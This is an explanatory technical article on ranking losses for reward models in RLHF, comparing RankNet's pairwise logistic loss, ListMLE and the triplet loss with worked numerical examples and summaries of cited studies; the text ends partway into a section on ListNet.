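# Ranking losses for learning from human preferences: RankNet, ListMLE and triplet loss compared

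## What does a reward model learn from, and what does a ranking loss do?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Developers train it on human judgements so that the responses people prefer get higher scores. They then use its scores in place of human judgements to train another AI system, usually a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A ranking loss is the formula that turns the human judgements into a training signal for the reward model. Three ranking losses with different origins are the pairwise logistic loss, which the ranking method RankNet applied to web search in 2005; ListMLE, which fits a whole ranked list at once; and the triplet loss, which comes from the study of similarity.

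A reward model stands in for human judges because reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earns reward, needs far more judgments than people can give. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, because a learned reward model supplied the rest. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 queries, which took under an hour to answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Their reward model was a copy of the language model GPT-2 with a new final layer that maps its internal representation of the text to one number. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe essentially the same design.

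### Why comparisons and not grades

Human scores are the most direct data for teaching a network to give scores, but one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a score depends on an unstated baseline, the behaviour the rater has come to expect from the system, whereas in a comparison the rater can see the baseline. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues mention in a footnote that people in their early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number.

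In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, once by grading them from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two at a time. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the grades. Comparing took about twelve times as many judgements as grading, with each expert making 612 comparisons, against 50 grades, to place 50 paintings on one aesthetic dimension. The extra judgements could have explained the higher agreement, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

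A smaller study found something similar, with more caveats. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions fitted images. Raters agreed with each other 95% of the time when comparing pairs of captioned images and 90% when comparing two captions for the same image. When the researchers converted the raters' grades into comparisons, agreement was 85%. But many of the pairs behind the 95% figure were easy, with an average gap of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, and the time per question differed only slightly (about 9.5 seconds against 10.2).

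Language models also judge more consistently when they compare two pieces directly than when they score each one separately. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), ranking creative writing by a model's separate scores was about 4.5 times noisier than asking the same model to compare two pieces. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed on which piece of advice ranked higher on two particular traits in 88% of pairs when they compared the pieces, and in 75% when they scored each piece separately. The reliability of separate scores also depends on what is being judged, and was much higher for general quality than for those traits.

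Comparisons can also work better than scores when human inconsistency plays no part. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which a program, rather than a human, supplied either a clip's true total reward or only which of two clips had the higher total. On simulated robotics tasks, predicting the comparisons worked much better than predicting the totals, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better.

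Comparisons are still noisy data. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, argues that forcing annotators to choose between two nearly equal options makes them invent a preference. It also criticizes graded scales, and cites about 89% agreement for a simpler method, yes-or-no checklists.

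Comparisons do not give scores an absolute scale. If a reward model adds 100 to every score, each response still beats the same responses as before, so comparison data cannot fix a zero point. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, therefore had to set one by hand, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Zhao and colleagues solved the same problem by keeping the grades on which experts agreed as fixed points for a ranking they had built from comparisons.

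### What happens to the score afterwards

The simplest way to use a reward model is to pick the best of several responses, without changing the language model. The language model writes, say, sixteen responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did not use the raw score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. They used

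$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from the start. The penalty matters because the reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what it learned from.

Picking the best of sixteen responses depends only on which one scores highest, so any change to the scores that keeps their order is harmless. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models could therefore agree on every ranking and still train noticeably different language models. In both uses, the score is not an absolute measure of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a proxy, and recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy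 on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

### Loss, gradient and likelihood in a small example

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0. A person ranks A first, B second and C third. The model's scores put A and B in the wrong order, but they order the two pairs that include C correctly.

A loss is a formula that takes the scores and the human judgement and returns a number, which is lower when the two fit better. The simplest loss would count the pairs in the wrong order, which here gives 1 out of 3. This count is no use for training, because training relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each adjustable number inside the network moved a little. The algorithm then changes those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If B's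 score drops from 2 to 1.9, the count is still 1, so the slope is zero and gives the algorithm no direction to follow. Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, makes the same point about the measures used to evaluate search engines, which stay flat until one document's score overtakes another's and then jump.

So people train on a smooth substitute, usually one based on likelihood, which is the probability that a model of human choice, given the current scores, assigns to the judgement the person made. The loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood, so it is small when the scores make the observed judgement probable and large when they make it improbable. The pairwise logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choices between two items, and ListMLE comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The triplet loss in its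 usual form is based on distances and has no such model of choice.

### Three families from document search

Researchers faced this problem with search engines before they faced it with language models. A query has many candidate documents, just as a prompt has many candidate responses, and someone has judged which documents are more relevant. Liu sorts the methods for learning from such judgements into three families, according to how many documents each term of the loss uses.

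A *pointwise* loss compares each item's score separately with a target grade. The person in the example gave no grades, but we can make some up from the positions, say 3, 2 and 1. The squared error is then $(1-3)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 5$. A training step would correctly raise A's score and leave B's unchanged, but it would also raise C's, even though C was already correctly ranked last. Enough steps would produce the right order, but part of the training would go into matching grades that the person never gave.

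A *pairwise* loss depends on the gap between two items' scores. The example yields three terms, for A over B, A over C and B over C. The scores put only the first pair in the wrong order, and its term pushes A's score up and B's down. Liu criticizes pairwise losses because a pair alone doesn't show where the two items stand in the full list or which other pairs came from the same query. A *list-wise* loss uses all three responses and their order in a single term, so it can take positions into account.

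In Liu's scheme, the family describes the loss, not the network. The network usually scores one item at a time in all three families, and Xiao and Zhu note that a reward model trained on pairs still scores each response independently in use. Some recent writers instead classify reward models by their output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a reward model "pointwise" if it scores a single response and "pairwise" if it picks the better of two. An ordinary reward model, which is trained on pairs but scores single responses, is therefore pairwise in Liu's scheme and pointwise in this one.

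### The forms feedback takes

The most common form of preference data is a comparison between two responses. Annotators may also say how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale from early RLHF work, which the developers reduced to a better-or-worse label before training. For InstructGPT, people ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four, reasoning that someone who has already read a prompt may as well look at several answers. Commercial image generators collect similar data when a user picks one image out of several.

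Papers handle ties differently. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, and trained the model towards a 50:50 prediction for those pairs. To build a test set for models that judge edited images, *EditScore* (2025) had experts sort five images into tiers and discarded pairs from the same tier.

Similarity judgements, unlike the others, contain no information about which response is better. If someone looks at responses A, B and C and says that A and B are the most alike, we learn that A is closer to B than to C and that B is closer to A than to C.

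| Feedback | In the example | What it leaves open | Losses that take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pair | A over B | Where C stands | Pairwise logistic loss (ListMLE gives the same formula for two items) |
| Full ranking of K responses | A over B over C | How large the gaps are | ListMLE directly; pairwise logistic loss after splitting into pairs |
| Best of K | A is the best of three | B against C | The first step of ListMLE alone; pairwise logistic loss on A over B and A over C |
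| Ranking with ties | A first, B and C level | How large the gap is | Pairwise logistic loss, with the tied pair dropped or set to 50:50; ListMLE only with an added rule for ties |
| Similarity judgement | A and B are most alike | Which response is better | Triplet loss |

### The data are one choice and the loss is another

Several rows of the table list more than one loss because the form in which people give their judgements does not determine which loss to use. Liu makes the same point about search, where the same judgements can be turned into training labels for any of the three families, though some conversions are awkward. For example, it is not obvious how to get a grade for each document from a set of pairwise preferences.

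In the standard case, InstructGPT, annotators ranked responses and the developers fitted a pairwise loss to the rankings. A ranking of K responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 responses give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36 (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*). *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists a later system, ALMoST, that also fitted a pairwise loss to rankings. Other developers have trained on whole rankings. The reward model behind the Starling language models, for example, used a list-wise loss of the Plackett–Luce kind. Ratings can also be converted into pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs derived from scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, with each pair drawn from five hypotheses that the same scientist had rated.

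Whether rankings are better than pairs is two questions. The first is whether ranked lists are worth collecting, and a fair test would hold the annotators' time fixed and vary the task. The second is whether a list-wise loss learns more from a ranking than a pairwise loss does, and a fair test would keep the rankings the same and change only the loss. An experiment that compares a list-wise loss on ranked lists with a pairwise loss on single pairs changes both the data and the loss. If the first combination performs better, the reason may simply be that it had more human judgement per prompt.

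The usual training record for a reward model has three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. People often call this record a triplet, and Christiano and colleagues stored their data as "triples" of two clips and a label. These terms can cause confusion because neither kind of record has anything to do with the triplet loss. That loss compares three items of the same kind, such as three responses or three photographs, and concerns which of them lie close together. In a preference record, the prompt is the question that both responses answer, and the standard loss is the pairwise logistic loss.

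## Is RankNet the same as the standard reward-model loss?

RankNet's loss is identical to the standard reward-model loss when every comparison has a definite winner, so that the targets are exactly 0 or 1. RankNet's loss also accepts targets between 0 and 1, which reward-model code usually leaves out.

RankNet came out of a project that began in 2004 to improve Microsoft's web search, according to the company's retrospective, *RankNet*. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) trained a small neural network on pairs of documents for the same query. Their data covered 17,004 queries, each with up to 1,000 documents, some of which people had graded from 1 to 5. They thought that learning to assign each document the right grade was a needlessly hard problem, because search users see only the order of the results.

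### From two scores to a loss

RankNet scores each item separately with the same network. Call the scores of two items $s_i$ and $s_j$. The next step is to take the gap between them and pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that item $i$ should rank higher, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The last step compares this probability with a target $\bar P_{ij}$, using the cross-entropy:

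$$C = -\bar P_{ij}\log P_{ij} - (1-\bar P_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij}).$$

If $i$ is definitely better according to the data, the target is 1, so the second term disappears and the loss is $-\log P_{ij}$, or $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, starts from a different place. Each item has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

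$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

An item twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two times out of three. If we write $p_i = e^{s_i}$, so that the score $s_i$ can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_i}$, we get the sigmoid of the score gap, as in RankNet. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all the judgements, so its negative logarithm is the sum of $-\log P_{ij}$. This is the loss that Lambert derives for reward models, and it is RankNet's loss with every target set to 1. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), who trained models to rank products for online shoppers, write in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* that the Bradley–Terry objective, RankNet and the RLHF reward-model loss are the same up to a constant that multiplies the gap.

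Many versions of the formula, including later accounts of RankNet, scale the score difference by a constant, often called a temperature, that makes the sigmoid steeper or flatter. A network that can rescale its output can cancel this constant, so it mostly affects the units of the score and how fast training goes.

### Ties and divided opinions

When the target is one half, RankNet's loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together. When the target is 0.7, the loss is smallest at a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring such targets by asking several people about the same pair. The usual reward-model code, including Lambert's example, takes only a chosen response and a rejected one, so it has no input for a vote split such as seven to three.

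The standard loss can still capture split votes and ties, because the cross-entropy is an average of the loss for "$i$ wins" and the loss for "$j$ wins", weighted by the target. Ten separate records, seven in one direction and three in the other, train the network in the same way as one record with a target of 0.7 and ten times the weight. A tie is equivalent to one record in each direction. Developers lose this information only if they reduce the votes to a majority label or discard the pair.

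Developers often throw pairs away. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for generated images and collected 9 to 19 votes on each pair they had annotated, but trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among the annotators. Xue and colleagues used language models as judges to build their test set, and dropped 12,350 of 23,000 pairs because the judges unanimously declared a tie. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robots with RankNet's loss and left out pairs with equal rewards to avoid forcing equal scores on them.

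Burges and colleagues tested whether training on ties helps. On artificial data, adding the tied pairs with a target of one half increased the number of training pairs from 101,858 to 122,500, and accuracy went from 69.0% to 68.8%. They concluded that ties made little difference for data of this kind. I would not rely on this result for human preferences, where ties can outnumber clear wins, as they did in the shopping data. Ties in the artificial data also meant only that two items had the same grade, not that a judge was undecided.

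Ma and colleagues, who call the standard loss "RankNet", tried another way of handling doubtful labels. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, and the loss averages the sigmoid over both images' possible scores. On four test sets, this version's accuracy in predicting human choices was 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points higher than that of plain RankNet with the same underlying network.

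### How each pair pushes the scores

In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 0, and a person ranked them A, B, C. Treating the ranking as three separate judgements gives the following losses.

| Judgement | Score gap | Probability under the model | Loss | Push on each score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
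| B over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The total loss is 1.753, and three quarters of it comes from the one pair in the wrong order.

The last column is the size of each loss's slope, which equals one minus the probability. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes these slopes as forces. Each pair pushes its preferred item up and the other item down by the same amount, and the total force on an item is the sum over all the pairs that contain it. The first pair pushes A up and B down by 0.731, the second pushes A up and C down by 0.269, and the third pushes B up and C down by 0.119. The total force is therefore 1.000 upwards on A, 0.612 downwards on B and 0.388 downwards on C. Training moves against the gradient, so the gradients on A, B and C have the opposite signs to these forces and are −1.000, 0.612 and 0.388.

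If we could move the scores directly by these amounts, A would rise to 2, B would fall to 1.388 and C would fall to −0.388. All three would then be in the right order, and the total loss would drop to 0.678. B's lead over C would shrink from 2 to 1.776, so the loss on that pair would rise slightly. This happens because the wrongly ordered pair, A and B, lowers B's score by much more than the pair B and C raises it. In a real network, training changes the scores only through the weights, so a step that helps one response can also shift the scores of many others.

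Adding up the forces on each document before updating the network also saves computing time. The original RankNet updated the network after every pair. Burges explains that adding up the forces first cut the training time for a query from nearly quadratic in the number of documents to nearly linear. The number of pairs is still quadratic, but handling a pair of numbers takes little computation compared with running a network.

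The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the score difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the scores are. When the score difference is large and in the wrong direction, the loss grows linearly. Burges and colleagues expected this to make the loss more robust to wrong labels than squared error, whose gradient keeps growing with the size of the error.

### What the scores mean after training

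The three gradients in the example add up to zero, as they always do, because each pair pushes one score up and the other down by the same amount. Comparisons therefore can't fix a zero point for the scores, and since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point is missing for each prompt separately. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every response to another would leave the loss unchanged. The network's average score for each prompt comes instead from its starting weights and the way it generalises, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another isn't evidence that the first response is better.

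A score gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response, whatever the two scores are. Gaps also add up along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, then A beats C with probability 0.69 under the model. Burges and colleagues proved that the probabilities for neighbouring items in a chain determine all the other pairwise probabilities.

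People's choices may be inconsistent, but RankNet can still train on them. For example, if one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal.

### Why the gaps can grow without limit

If every label for a pair prefers the same item, no finite score gap minimises the loss. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so widening the gap always lowers it, but by less and less. A hinge loss reaches zero at its margin, and widening the gap further has no effect on it.

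Burges and colleagues mentioned the Bradley–Terry model but thought it too restrictive, because no set of strengths can reproduce even a simple ranking in which A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C. A beats B with probability 1 only if B's strength is zero, and then B cannot beat C with probability 1. RankNet can still be trained towards a target of 1, but its probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, so they never reach 1 and the gap between the scores keeps growing.

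The same thing can happen to all the scores at once. If training has given A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order, the total loss is 0.753. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces the loss to about 0.0001 without changing the order. This is harmless when the scores are used to pick the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning it would make the drift penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

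Several things can stop the gap from growing. One is disagreement among people. If nine out of ten prefer A, the best gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Developers can get the same effect by replacing a target of 1 with, say, 0.95, which stops the gap at about 2.9. They can also penalise large weights or stop training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Since all the pairs share one network, widening the gap on one pair may also increase the loss on others.

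Xue and colleagues found that training pushed their models' scores towards the extremes, which made it harder to collect more data. They had planned to send the judges the pairs with the smallest score gaps, which they expected to be the hardest. After training, these were mostly pairs of two good products or two bad ones, which the judges also considered tied. The share of pairs that produced a clear, agreed label fell from 26% to 6%. They did not test whether the unbounded loss pushed the scores to the extremes, but one would expect it to.

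### When the data are scores to begin with

RankNet's original data were grades, which Burges and colleagues turned into pairs. Krack and colleagues similarly turned computed rewards for simulated robot tasks into pairs, partly because pairs let each task keep its own reward scale. Both groups could have fitted the numbers directly. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when it is better to use pairs.

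They consider a dataset with several responses to each prompt and a noisy numerical score for each response. Their pointwise method, *value regression*, minimises the squared error between predicted and observed scores. Their pairwise method, *value difference regression*, does the same for the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. This is equivalent to value regression with the average error for each prompt subtracted before squaring.

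Their main assumption is that the true reward has two parts,

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x),$$

where $f^*$ is something the scorer can learn and $b^*$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt and can take any form. For example, a judge may give low marks to every answer to a question they dislike. The offset makes no difference to which response is best. A pointwise scorer still tries to fit it, and if it can't, the attempt may distort the part that matters. In a difference between two responses to the same prompt, the offset cancels out.

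Lee and colleagues first prove error bounds for the case where the scorer is chosen from a finite list. Unlike the bound for the pairwise method, the bound for the pointwise method includes a misfit term that doesn't shrink with more data. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case where the pointwise method keeps choosing inferior responses, while the pairwise method almost certainly chooses the best ones given enough prompts.

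The result is less one-sided for linear scorers, which give each response a weighted sum of known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the squared error are

$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \dots + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of scored responses, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the scores and $R$ is the largest possible reward. $\varepsilon$ is the misfit caused by the offset, and the dots stand for other terms that vanish when $\varepsilon$ does. There are $d$ features, and $d_C$ independent combinations of them vary between responses to the same prompt. $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme the most unusual response can be, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for the difference between two responses.

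Comparing pairs removes $\varepsilon$, but $\alpha_C$ can be much larger than $\alpha_0$. Suppose one prompt has two kinds of response, and a single feature equals 1 for the common kind and 2 for the rare kind. If 1% of responses are rare, $\alpha_0$ is about 2 and $\alpha_C$ is about 7. Most pairs contain two common responses, whose difference is only noise, whereas the pointwise method can learn the feature's weight from the common responses alone.

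A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt shows both effects. Each number below is the reward lost by the pointwise method minus that lost by the pairwise method, so a negative number favours pointwise. A single property of a response determines its reward, and "rare" means having the less common value of that property.

| Share of rare responses | No prompt offset | Moderate offset (0.5) | Large offset (2) |
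| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0090 | +0.1250 |

In this simulation, the pairwise method was the safer choice unless the responses to each prompt were all alike in the respect that mattered. In that case there were no informative pairs, and the method failed badly. With even a few informative pairs, the pointwise method's advantage was tiny, while the pairwise method's could be large.

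Lee and colleagues then tried both methods on text. They generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a small Llama model and scored them with three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and used them to pick responses for the other 200. The pairwise method lost significantly less reward under all three reward models when it had at least 64 scored responses per prompt. With 512, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less. InstructGPT's annotators ranked far fewer responses per prompt, between four and nine, and the scores in this experiment came from reward models rather than people.

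The theory covers squared differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss. The offset cancels in RankNet too, because its loss depends only on gaps. But hard labels don't record how large the observed gaps were, so the error bounds don't carry over to RankNet trained on them. Lee and colleagues used the logistic loss in one small experiment, where a learned scorer guided a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the pairwise version solved 16 of 100 test problems and pointwise regression solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. The search was run only once for each method, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

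## How does ListMLE learn from a whole ranking?

RankNet's loss splits a ranking of A, B and C into three pairwise comparisons and adds up their losses. ListMLE instead uses the likelihood of the complete order under the Plackett–Luce model. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), a paper on software for fitting the model, Luce published the underlying choice rule in 1959 and Plackett derived the model in 1975.

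### A ranking as a series of choices

Under Plackett–Luce, a person ranks a list by picking the best item, setting it aside, picking the best of what is left, and so on. Each item has a strength $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score, just as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of picking an item is its share of the combined strength of all the items still available. The function that turns scores into such shares is the softmax. If $z_i$ is the score of the item that the person put in position $i$, the probability of the whole ranking is

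$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because the last item has no competitors left.

In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 0, so their strengths are 2.718, 7.389 and 1. A's share of the total is 0.245. Once A is out of the way, B's share of what remains is 0.881. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.245 × 0.881, or 0.216. The six possible orders share out the probability like this:

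| Order | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| B, A, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, C, A | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |

A comes before C in the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.731. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability for a score gap of 1. The two match because, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes, if a full list follows Plackett–Luce, any subset of it does too, with the same strengths. A reward model trained on rankings can therefore also predict the result of a single comparison.

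When K = 2, there is only one choice to make, and the formula becomes $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$, the Bradley–Terry probability. Its negative logarithm is the pairwise logistic loss that RankNet uses, so ListMLE and RankNet can differ only on lists of three or more items.

All this depends on Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two items to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Here the odds of picking A over B are 0.37 to 1, with or without C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call the axiom the defining property of Plackett–Luce. Critics consider the axiom too restrictive for real choices. The direction of ranking also affects the probabilities. If the person had instead ruled out the worst item first, then the next worst, following the same rule with negated scores, the order A, B, C would have had a probability of 0.179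 instead of 0.216.

### The same probabilities from noisy scores

The model can also be derived by assuming that a person forms one impression of each item, equal to its score plus random noise, and then sorts the items by these impressions instead of choosing them step by step. If the noise is independent for each item and follows a Gumbel distribution, the rankings follow Plackett–Luce exactly. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$, so large positive values are more common than large negative ones.

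To see why this works, take the probability density that item $i$ makes an impression of exactly $x$ and every other item falls below $x$. Multiplying the density for item $i$ by the probabilities for the others gives

$$e^{s_i-x}\exp(-Se^{-x}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{S}\times Se^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x}), \qquad S=\sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The first factor on the right is the softmax probability of picking item $i$. The second is the density of the highest impression, which is the same for every $i$. So the softmax gives the probability of each item coming first, and the value of the highest impression is independent of which item produced it.

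That independence also applies to second place. Suppose A comes first with an impression of $x$. All we learn about B and C is that the higher of their two impressions is below $x$. By the same argument, applied to B and C alone, the height of that impression is independent of which of them produced it. Second place is therefore a new softmax choice between B and C, and the argument repeats down the list. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) prove the general result in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* and use it to sample sentences from a language model without repeats.

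*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) cites a proof that, among models of this kind, only Gumbel noise gives rankings that satisfy Luce's axiom. The derivation also shows that the comparisons within one ranking are not independent, because noise that raises A's score helps A against both B and C, which affects how efficiently a pairwise loss can use the ranking.

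### Computing the loss

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced ListMLE as a training method for search engines. Taking the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce formula turns the product into a sum:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{z_j} - z_i\Big].$$

A program can compute it in four steps:

1. Score every response and put the scores in the order of the human ranking, best first. In the example this gives 1, 2, 0.
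2. Starting from the bottom, keep a running value of the logarithm of the summed exponentials. This gives 0 for C alone, 2.127 for B and C, and 2.408 for all three.
3. At every position except the last, subtract the item's own score from the running value. This gives 2.408 − 1 = 1.408 for A and 2.127 − 2 = 0.127 for B.
4. Add up the differences, which gives a loss of 1.535.

Almost all of the loss comes from the first choice, where the person picked A even though the model scored B higher. The second choice adds the same loss that RankNet gives the pair B over C, because it is the same comparison.

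Each running value is computed from the one below it, so the work after sorting grows in proportion to K. Programs subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, since the exponential of a large score would overflow. The code in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recomputes the sum at every position, so the number of operations grows with the square of K. With eight responses, this still takes far less computation than running the network. The code also divides the loss by K − 1 so that long lists don't count for more than short ones.

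### How the push differs from RankNet's

At each choice, the gradient pushes the chosen item's score up with a strength of one minus its probability, and pushes the score of every other available item down with a strength equal to that item's probability. In the table, a negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice: A from A, B and C | −0.755 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
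| Second choice: B from B and C | 0 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| ListMLE total | −0.755 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
| Pairwise total | −1.000 | 0.612 | 0.388 |

Both losses raise A's score and lower the other two, but ListMLE concentrates more of the downward push on the item most likely to outrank the person's choice. Here that item is B, which gets 72% of the downward push under ListMLE and 61% under the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss compares A and C alone and gives C a 0.269 chance of ranking higher, so it pushes the two apart by that much. ListMLE compares all three items for first place, and B takes most of the probability. C has only a 0.090 chance of coming first, so it gets a much smaller push from this comparison.

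Moving the scores directly by these amounts would give 1.755 for A, 1.454 for B and −0.209 for C. The order would then be right, and the loss would fall from 1.535 to 0.805.

The two losses also scale differently with the length of the list. In ListMLE, the top item is the correct choice only once, so the upward push on it can never exceed 1. In RankNet, the top item of a nine-response ranking is the preferred item in eight pairs, so the upward push on it can approach 8 if the scores are badly wrong. The downward push on the bottom item can approach 8 under either loss.

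Like RankNet, ListMLE tends to widen the gaps between scores without limit. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* keeps the best-fitting scores finite by adding artificial comparisons between each item and a hypothetical one.

### A ranking does not set an absolute scale

List-wise models learn only differences in reward, as pairwise Bradley–Terry models do. Roitman's guide is mistaken when it lists as an advantage of list-wise models that they "learn absolute reward scale". Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every strength by $e^c$, and this factor cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of each fraction in the Plackett–Luce formula. Scores of 101, 102 and 100 therefore have the same loss as 1, 2 and 0, which is 1.535. As with RankNet, the gradients in each row of the table above add up to zero. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues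 (2026) use the Plackett–Luce loss to combine several reward models into one, and they state that rankings determine a reward only up to an additive constant.

Longer lists don't help, since each prompt still has its own free constant however many responses people rank.

"Scale" could also mean the size of the gaps between scores. Both losses constrain that: doubling the scores in the example raises the ListMLE loss to 2.161 and the pairwise loss from 1.753 to 2.272. A single ranking doesn't record how much better the first response is than the third, although Roitman says it does. A person writes down A, B, C whether A is much better than the others or only slightly better. With either loss, information about the size of a gap comes from how often people disagree and from the assumed form of the noise. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Roitman recommends centring rewards because the raw outputs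 can have an arbitrary offset. That advice applies equally to a reward model trained with ListMLE.

### ListNet and its need for target scores

ListMLE was a response to an earlier list-wise method, ListNet, which Cao, Qin and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Rank* (2007). ListNet also uses Plackett–Luce, but it compares two distributions over rankings, one computed from the network's scores and the other from a set of target scores. Its loss is the cross-entropy between them. Comparing every possible order is out of the question for all but short lists, since 15 items have about 1.3 trillion orders. The practical version therefore compares only each item's probability of coming first:

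$$L = -\sum_{i} P_{\text{target}}(i \text{ first})\,\log P_{\text{model}}(i \text{ first}).$$

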